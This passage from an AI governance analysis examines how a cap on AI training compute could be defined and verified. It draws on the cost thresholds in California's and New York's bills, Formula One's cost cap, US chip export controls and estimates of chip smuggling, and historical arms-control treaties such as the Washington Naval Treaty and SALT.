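Lawmakers in both states chose a standard price of this kind. California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, began in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no mention of cost. The version that the legislature passed covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations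 and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* values compute at average cloud prices when training starts, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The company would therefore have worked out for itself whether the law applied to it. At $3 per chip-hour, the example run costs $170 million, so the law would have covered the model. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same number of operations takes half as many chip-hours and costs $84 million, so the model would have been exempt.

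As computing got cheaper, the dollar threshold would have exempted more models every year. If rental prices per FLOP halve every two and a half years, the cost of the 16-bit run falls below $100 million in less than two years. Inside Global Tech notes that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold, which the bill tied to inflation. Exempting more models over time may be acceptable in a test meant to spare smaller firms, but it would be a serious flaw in a limit on capability.

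New York next tried a cost test in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), went furthest towards auditing spending. It would have required large developers to report the total compute cost of their frontier models to the state's attorney general every year, along with an outside auditor's report on whether they had obeyed the law's transparency rules. Fines would have been a percentage of the cost the developer reported. A developer that declared $1 billion could have been fined $50 million for a first violation, so it would have had a good reason to declare less.

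In June, the New York State Senate passed a weaker version that counted only the "final training run", valued at published cloud prices, and dropped both the audit and the cost report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained that the bill as a whole lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

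| Version | Models covered | Companies with the main duties | Highest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Above $100 million on frontier models in total and $5 million on one | 5% of reported compute cost, then 15% |
| Passed, June 2025 | The same, but distilled models only above $5 million | Above $100 million on frontier models in total | $10 million, then $30 million |
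| Final, March 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the last change as following California, whose 2025 law has no cost test either. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those used in the original training run. It also adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the main duties by splitting itself up.

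Revenue is much easier to check than training cost because companies already report it to investors and tax offices, but it is a poor measure of training spending. A start-up with billions from investors and no customers could train an enormous model and still escape the duties for large developers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so the state will never have applied its original cost test. California and New York used dollar thresholds only to decide which companies had safety duties, and neither law would have limited spending.

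### Auditing shares of compute instead

An auditor could check the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research without knowing any prices. The auditor would add up the chip-hours used for each purpose and divide by the total. Data centres already use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and its logs record which job ran where and for how long. Neither a discount from an investor nor the age of a chip affects those logs, though the auditor would have to weight faster chips more heavily.

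The AI Futures Project would give auditors the access of a privileged employee to check whether work labelled as serving customers actually did so. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh. The auditors could also use AI systems to read the logs, then wipe the systems' memories to protect trade secrets. The group says a company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but argues that others would catch this more easily than a biased judgement about risk, because the company's percentage either meets the minimum or doesn't.

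This argument is persuasive for companies under one government, though the numbers are less clear-cut than claimed. Someone still has to label each job as training or not, and a model that serves customers may also produce training data. The logs belong to the company, so an auditor has to confirm that they are complete and include chips rented from other firms. Financial records help most with checking completeness. If a company's accounts show payments for 100,000 chips and its logs cover 80,000, the auditor can ask about the other 20,000. The supplier's accounts also record the sale, so the company can't hide it without the supplier's cooperation. Spending is therefore more useful for finding missing chips than as the quantity to limit.

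### Limits on military budgets

Governments have faced the same accounting problems when trying to limit military spending. The League of Nations made the most thorough attempt. A draft disarmament convention of 1930 included ceilings on yearly defence spending, and a committee of budget experts then designed a standard form for states to report their spending. After the Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, a technical committee examined states' defence budgets and accounts to see whether a ceiling could work.

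The members found that states recorded the same things differently. One country paid volunteers a full wage, while another paid conscripts very little. Civilian ministries paid for roads, airfields and training that also had military uses. Budgets differed from what governments later spent, and currencies were unstable after Britain left the gold standard in 1931. The experts partly addressed these problems by comparing each state's spending with its own earlier spending rather than with its rivals' spending.

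That made the accounting more manageable, but countries still disagreed about how strong each should be. A ceiling on spending leaves existing weapons in place, so it favours countries that have already armed. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had largely disarmed, demanded equal rights, and France feared what Germany would do with them. The United States preferred published accounts to ceilings, partly because its volunteer forces cost so much per soldier. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the wider negotiations failed, along with the plan for a binding ceiling. The accounting problems made agreement harder, but the dispute over relative strength ended the talks.

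Forty years later, the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly adopted the proposal in resolution 3093 of December 1973, but such resolutions are only recommendations. China voted against it, while the United States, Britain and France abstained, and no joint cut followed.

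The Western governments had good reason to be cautious, because the official Soviet defence budget was widely thought to leave out most military spending. In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put the true total at 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the official figure of about 20 billion. If the gap was similar in 1973, a 10% cut in the published budget would have been less than 3% of actual military spending. The Soviet Union could also have moved that amount to another ministry's budget without cutting anything.

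The same session of the General Assembly asked experts to study how states could measure and compare their military budgets. Their work led to a standard reporting form, which the UN adopted in 1980 after a trial. It divides spending by type, such as pay, equipment and research, and by branch of the armed forces. States still report every year, but reporting is voluntary, nobody audits the figures, and fewer than half of UN members have taken part in any one year. The experts had hoped reliable figures would make reductions possible, but the states whose budgets mattered most were reluctant to supply them. The Soviet Union, for example, did not report until 1990.

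A freeze on AI spending would run into both difficulties. If every developer had to keep spending at its current level, the leaders would keep their lead and the others would have the same complaint as Germany. An equal ceiling in dollars would buy different amounts of research in the United States and China, because wages, electricity prices and the available chips differ. A state could also secretly pay for a model from a military or intelligence budget that foreign accountants would never see.

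### Formula One's caps

Since 2021 the FIA, the governing body of Formula One motor racing, has set a binding cap on what each team may spend per year on its car and racing operations. The FIA's *Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2024) list the cap's aims as closer competition, fairness and the teams' financial stability. Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* puts the 2026 cap at $215 million, plus $1.8 million for each race beyond 21.

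Formula 1's cost cap raised the same questions as a limit on training costs would. The rules exclude drivers' pay and a team's three highest salaries, according to RacingNews365, and they give the Swiss-based Audi team a higher cap because Swiss wages are 35–45% above those in Britain and Italy. Equipment used to fall under a separate limit of up to $36 million over four years. From 2026 its yearly depreciation counts towards the main cap instead, and Formula One History's *F1 2026* attributes much of the cap's rise from $135 million to such changes in definition. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Regulations* (2025) also define which companies in a team's group must report, which costs they may leave out and which they must adjust.

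Formula 1 teams submit an interim report and a full-year report to the FIA's Cost Cap Administration, which can also monitor them during the year. Checking the 2024 accounts took seven months, according to the FIA (2025), and the results came out ten months after the year ended. The accountants also needed engineering knowledge, because they had to assess the technical side of development work before deciding how to treat its cost, according to the FIA as quoted in RACER's *FIA confirms nine teams in compliance with F1 cost cap* (2025). Nine of the ten teams complied. Aston Martin committed only a procedural breach, for reasons outside its control, and accepted a settlement without a fine, as reported in Formula 1's *FIA confirm findings from 2024 Cost Cap review*.

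The most serious case so far concerned 2021, the cap's first year. The FIA found that Red Bull had left out or understated costs in 13 areas, including catering, and had exceeded its limit of about £118 million by £1.86 million, or 1.6%. With a tax credit correctly applied, the excess would have been about £433,000, or 0.4%. In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing for a year. The audit was precise enough to find an overspend of less than 2%, but it came long after the season had ended, and Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen kept the 2021 championship.

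The cut in testing was possible because Formula One also limits the computing that teams use to simulate airflow over a car, along with their time in wind tunnels. The rules measure it as

computing used = processor cores × seconds of simulation × clock speed.

From 2022 the allowance depended on a team's place in the championship, ranging from 70% of a standard amount for the winner to 115% for the team in tenth place. Red Bull's penalty reduced its 70% to 63%. Like a FLOP cap, the formula doesn't measure how good the results are. A team with better simulation software, or with processors that do more work in each clock cycle, learns more from the same allowance.

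A regulator of AI companies could partly copy the FIA's powers. Under the FIA's *Financial Regulations* (2026), a team that enters the Formula One championship agrees to the cost cap and to the penalties for breaking it. There are only 11 teams, they all race in public, and engineers who move between them know roughly what a part should cost. Each team also gains when its rivals keep to the limit. A government could make audits a condition for operating large clusters on its territory. It would need faster checks than Formula One has, since a large training run can be over in 100 days, and it might have to approve large purchases of computing in advance.

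Nobody can exclude a country from AI development the way a racing team can be excluded from a championship, and a state can benefit from a secret model without prize money or the right to compete. A racing team that cheats gains a few tenths of a second a lap, which the FIA can offset by cutting the team's testing time the following year. If a state used hidden spending to build a decisively more capable model, discovering it ten months later might be too late for any penalty to undo the advantage.

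## What chip export controls show about enforcement

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's computing power by controlling exports of AI chips. This is the largest attempt so far to restrict another country's compute. The controls aim to deny chips to a rival and don't limit how many American companies can buy. China hasn't agreed to them, so it has no duty to let American officials inspect its data centres or to help them in other ways.

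The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US chip export controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to export a controlled chip.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dates the first rule to 7 October 2022. The rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were legal to sell for a year. They had slower links than the A100 and H100 but about the same arithmetic speed.

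In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended licensing to 43 countries because middlemen were passing chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. BIS didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. The table gives estimates of legal Nvidia sales from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk.

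| Period | What the rule tested | Main chips sold to China | Number sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nothing | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Arithmetic speed and link speed | A800, H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Stricter arithmetic limits, performance density | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The last row understates what China gained, because H100-equivalents don't measure memory speed. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at inference, so the chip could also help with reinforcement learning.

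BIS now measures chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand.

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast but uses half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. Negotiators of a chip limit could use TPP to avoid arguing about precision, although a cap on total FLOP would still have to specify the precision.

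The US has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of some chips case by case, covering those with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, including the H200. A month earlier, President Trump had announced that the US would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The rule capped exports to China at half of the volume sold in the United States, which IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put at about 890,000 chips.

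*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added more compute than was smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to the best estimate.

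### How many chips smugglers moved

That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of the compute in China.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then increased it for undetected cases. The median assumption was that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. This method gave a median of 530,000. Second, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers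 in 2024. This method gave a median of 700,000.

The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both depend on what journalists found. Epoch AI also based its detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its combined range is narrower than either separate range partly because it averaged random draws from the two models. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 isn't independent of Epoch AI's, because both drew on an earlier CNAS study, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024.

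Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Courts have yet to test many of these allegations, and a single new case can change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro news.

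The Megaspeed discrepancy shows that comparing import records with a physical count can reveal missing chips, but acting on the result took much longer. According to a New York Times investigation described by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents looked into Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026.

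Epoch AI estimates that the missing processors are equivalent to 111,000 H100s. In a single cluster, they could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two or three weeks. Investigators can spend a year on a smuggling case and still make the next shipment harder, but if they took that long to investigate a breach of a compute cap, the forbidden model would already have been trained.

### Renting chips outside China

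A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them. In 2023 BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operated. The rule left unclear whether someone else could buy the chips and rent them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of AI chips.

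Analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left this route open on purpose. The route let the US government see some of what Chinese technology companies were doing, brought business to American cloud providers, and gave Washington the option of threatening to close it.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed much wider limits, requiring licences worldwide and capping chips for many individual countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows how well national chip quotas would have worked.

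On 16 November 2026 BIS released a narrower rule on rented compute, which took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

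Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid. Linked data centres are counted together, and access through an intermediary also counts. A data centre that begins renting to Chinese companies needs a licence even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

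The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP and a month to reach 10^24. A similar threshold could help enforce a cap near the frontier, but would be far too high for MIRI's draft treaty.

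The rule has other gaps. It doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in shops and on social media. DayOne, which operates the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS would have to find out whether ByteDance was using its chips to rank videos or to train a model, and inspectors would face the same problem under a cap.

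Courts may also have to decide whether BIS has authority over remote access. BIS earlier supported a bill to give it that authority, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

### How much compute China rents

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents located in other countries, more than a third of China's total. Its simulation assigned ranges to known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, used confirmed chip counts where available, and estimated other rentals from tender documents and news reports. The result was then scaled up to allow for undiscovered rentals. The 90% range was 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the author called this estimate the most uncertain part of his work.

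Using a new model in November, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute. The amount of rented compute had not fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented clusters useful for frontier work total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so a one-fifth share implies that China has around 6 million in total, more than twice the April figure. Rented chips still make up about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips are.

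Data on large sites suggest that Chinese companies rent a substantial amount of compute overseas. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. BIS could therefore check most of the tracked capacity by visiting a few buildings, though it could easily miss smaller rentals.

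ChinaTalk expects that, by the end of 2028, the rule will have delayed the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month for every 10% of this rented compute it blocks. Blocking half would cause a delay of a little over five months. The delay is in compute, not capability, and it depends on licensing decisions that BIS hasn't yet made.

### Location checks

If chips transmitted their location, BIS could notice diversion sooner. The proposed Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way to detect diversion. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

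The act lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The department could require chips to answer location signals, or it could accept company declarations or inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March allows "periodic" inspections. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can bring missing chips back or hide evidence beforehand. The same version gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement.

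In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits.

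This is strong evidence that chips sold to ordinary customers can be tracked, but it doesn't show that tracking would work against a state that can fake a chip's location.

China objected to such features before Congress had approved any. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It cited both American calls for location tracking and claims that the technology to track and remotely disable chips was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. China has reason to resist a device that lets an American company or agency locate its chips or switch them off. It might accept one that Chinese engineers helped design and test and that gave both governments the same information, but the export controls provide no evidence of whether it would.

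### A smaller supply and a narrow gap

Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's compute. ChinaTalk's April estimate comes to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total at the time.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
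| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. Without the controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more Nvidia chips, since they were willing to pay smugglers a premium for them. Nobody knows how many more they would have bought, or how much less China would have invested in its own chips.

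The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, which critics can cite as evidence against the controls. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. The gap is this small partly because Chinese laboratories still got access to restricted chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that they had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that they could obtain only by renting or smuggling. A White House official has also accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand and copying from an American model. Gear Live notes that nobody has adjudicated the allegation.

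Even without leaks, the controls could have cut China's compute substantially and still left its laboratories only months behind. Suppose China has one-seventh as much compute as everyone else, and its largest runs are smaller in the same proportion. If training compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute of frontier runs grows 15-fold a year, and China is less than nine months behind. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the delay is about seven months. Distillation and other shortcuts for followers could reduce it further.

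### What would change under an agreed cap

Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so buyers there have little reason to fear the police. Under an agreed cap, possessing undeclared chips would be a crime in every member state, and foreign inspectors could compare shipping records with what they found in data centres. Private smuggling should be much harder than it is now. But if a government itself decided to hide chips, its police and customs officers would again protect the buyers, and the Epoch AI estimate shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear under those conditions.

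A cap on training compute that recorded only where chips were, or who owned them, would miss a developer that rented from several companies in several countries. To catch this, data centres would have to identify their large customers and report how much compute each one used, and regulators would need to combine these reports across borders. The United States took more than four years after its first chip controls to adopt a rule on rented compute, so a treaty should include one from the start.

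Governments may also lose interest in strict enforcement when it costs their own companies money. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove another restriction on chip sales from the annual defence bill. The policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the new rental rule's success would depend entirely on enforcement. A compute cap would restrict American AI developers as well as chip sellers, so domestic pressure to weaken it could be much stronger. A treaty might resist that pressure better because other countries would have to agree to relax it.

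We can learn very little from export controls about whether inspectors can limit how declared chips are used. BIS has mostly controlled who receives chips, and it has never had to show that a permitted buyer kept its training runs below a certain size. Under the exemption for recommender systems, BIS will have to distinguish between uses of the same chips on a large scale for the first time, starting with the licences that data centres must obtain by February 2027.

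## What arms treaties that capped countable things achieved

Export controls restrict a rival without its consent, whereas a compute cap between the United States and China would be closer to an arms treaty, in which rivals agree to limit their own weapons and find a way to check each other's compliance. Earlier treaties capped the tonnage of warships, the number of missile launchers and the size of nuclear explosions. Governments mostly kept to these limits, with some minor cheating, but they often improved their weapons in ways the limits didn't cover.

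### Battleships by the ton

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battle fleets. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) once replacements were complete: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The three largest navies gave up 70 existing or planned ships between them, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start a new one for ten years.

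The treaty had no inspectors. A government replacing a ship had to tell the others when it laid the keel and how large the ship would be. The others relied on spies and newspapers to catch lies. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this was enough for battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty accepted the risk of missing a small excess in tonnage because a large one would be noticed.

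Some navies cheated on this scale. Italy's Littorio-class battleships of the 1930s exceeded 40,000 tons, although Italy declared them within the limit. The treaty also limited cruisers, which are smaller warships, to 10,000 tons each. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, puts the Japanese cruiser Nachi at about 11,250 tons and says the naval staff knowingly exceeded the limit.

Navies also exploited the definitions. The treaty measured a ship's weight without its fuel or reserve boiler water. Britain protected its Nelson-class battleships against torpedoes with layers of water, and made that water usable in the boilers so that it didn't count. The United States claimed 3,000 extra tons for two aircraft carriers under a clause meant for rebuilding old ships. Developers would have similar reasons to argue about which operations count towards a FLOP cap.

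The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number a navy could have, so navies began competing to build cruisers of the maximum size. A compute cap that limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs leaves a similar gap. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap for Britain, the United States and Japan by capping the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Japan had demanded 70% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and accepted 60%.

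The negotiators expected technology to change. Navies could rebuild their old battleships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, adding at most 3,000 tons to each, and most navies could not improve the main guns or side armour. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* notes that this broke with the normal practice of constantly updating major warships. The treaty also called for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. Eight years was a reasonable interval for battleships, but if AI training methods become three times as efficient each year, they will improve more than 6,500-fold in that time.

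Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, which ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. Many of its naval officers had resented the 60% ratio from the start because they believed they needed 70% to defeat the American fleet. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade, though other kinds of arming continued. In 1937, with the limits gone, Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. Japan hid the ship so well that Western navies underestimated its size for years, which suggests that spies could count battleships more reliably than they could estimate their size.

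### Missile launchers and the warheads on top

The closest parallel to a fixed compute cap is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A launcher was a silo or a submarine tube. The United States had 1,054 on land and 656 in submarines. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and could have up to 950 in submarines if it retired older launchers.

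Both sides checked the freeze by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal launchers. Similar talks had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors.

The Soviet Union had been adding roughly 200 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s, and the freeze stopped that growth. In 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers on land and 950 in submarines. But the agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads, known as MIRVs, that could each hit a different target. The table shows the number of American warheads that could be aimed separately, assuming a typical load of ten on each Poseidon missile.

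| Missiles in American launchers by the late 1970s | Launchers | Warheads with one per missile | Warheads by the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II and Titan II (land) | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The number of warheads more than quadrupled without any additional launchers. The Soviet Union followed a few years later and had MIRVs in 752 launchers by 1979. The increase in warheads overstates the gain in destructive power, because the new warheads were much smaller than the old ones, but a missile that could hit ten targets was still far more useful than one that could hit a single target.

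The negotiators knew about this problem. In 1970 the United States had proposed banning MIRVs, with inspections, and the Soviet Union had proposed a ban that allowed tests and required no inspections. Neither accepted the other's terms. Satellite photographs could show silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the two sides limited what they could count.

A fixed FLOP cap has the same weakness, but it would show much sooner. The American increase took about eight years, at roughly 20% a year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the largest run allowed under a fixed cap would gain as much in 16 months. Finke recommends an initial term of five years for a compute cap, the same as for the SALT I freeze, and that is nearly four times as long as those 16 months.

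The next agreement, SALT II in 1979, limited the number of launchers for missiles with MIRVs and capped the number of warheads on each type of missile. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Satellites and radar could follow test flights, so nobody had to look inside a missile to apply this rule. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986. Negotiators of a compute cap could try a similar rule that counts every model made with a known method as if it used that method fully, but training runs have no equivalent of a test flight that another country can watch.

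### The size of underground nuclear tests

A dispute about inspections also shaped the first limits on nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. According to a 2026 essay on the defence website War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical calculation, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but left underground tests legal. Testing moved underground, and both countries tested more after the treaty than before it.

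In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they agreed to limit underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side would estimate the other's explosions from seismic waves. The usual relationship is

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield),

where the yield is in kilotons and b is about 0.75. The constant a depends on the rock. The old, hard rock at the main Soviet test site transmitted seismic waves better than the ground in Nevada, which made a about 0.35 higher. An analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three, so a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

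This led to years of argument. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests directly, using a cable buried near the explosion. The speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable revealed the yield. Two years later the two countries agreed on a protocol that allowed such measurements for tests expected to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after its signing and after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

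Outside estimates of training compute can also be off by a factor of two or more, and a treaty that relied on them would lead to accusations that nobody could settle. The 1988 experiment is a reason to test verification methods jointly before an agreement depends on them, although governments would need to work much faster than they did on test yields.

### Missile treaties with inspectors

The most successful treaties allowed foreign inspectors into military sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone couldn't verify this ban because many of the missiles were on trucks, which could move at night. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched.

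According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States proposed in the early 1980s that inspectors could visit nearly any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The Americans then suggested inspecting only one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were more worried about exposing waste and incompetence than about the military balance. Each side accepted that it might miss some violations.

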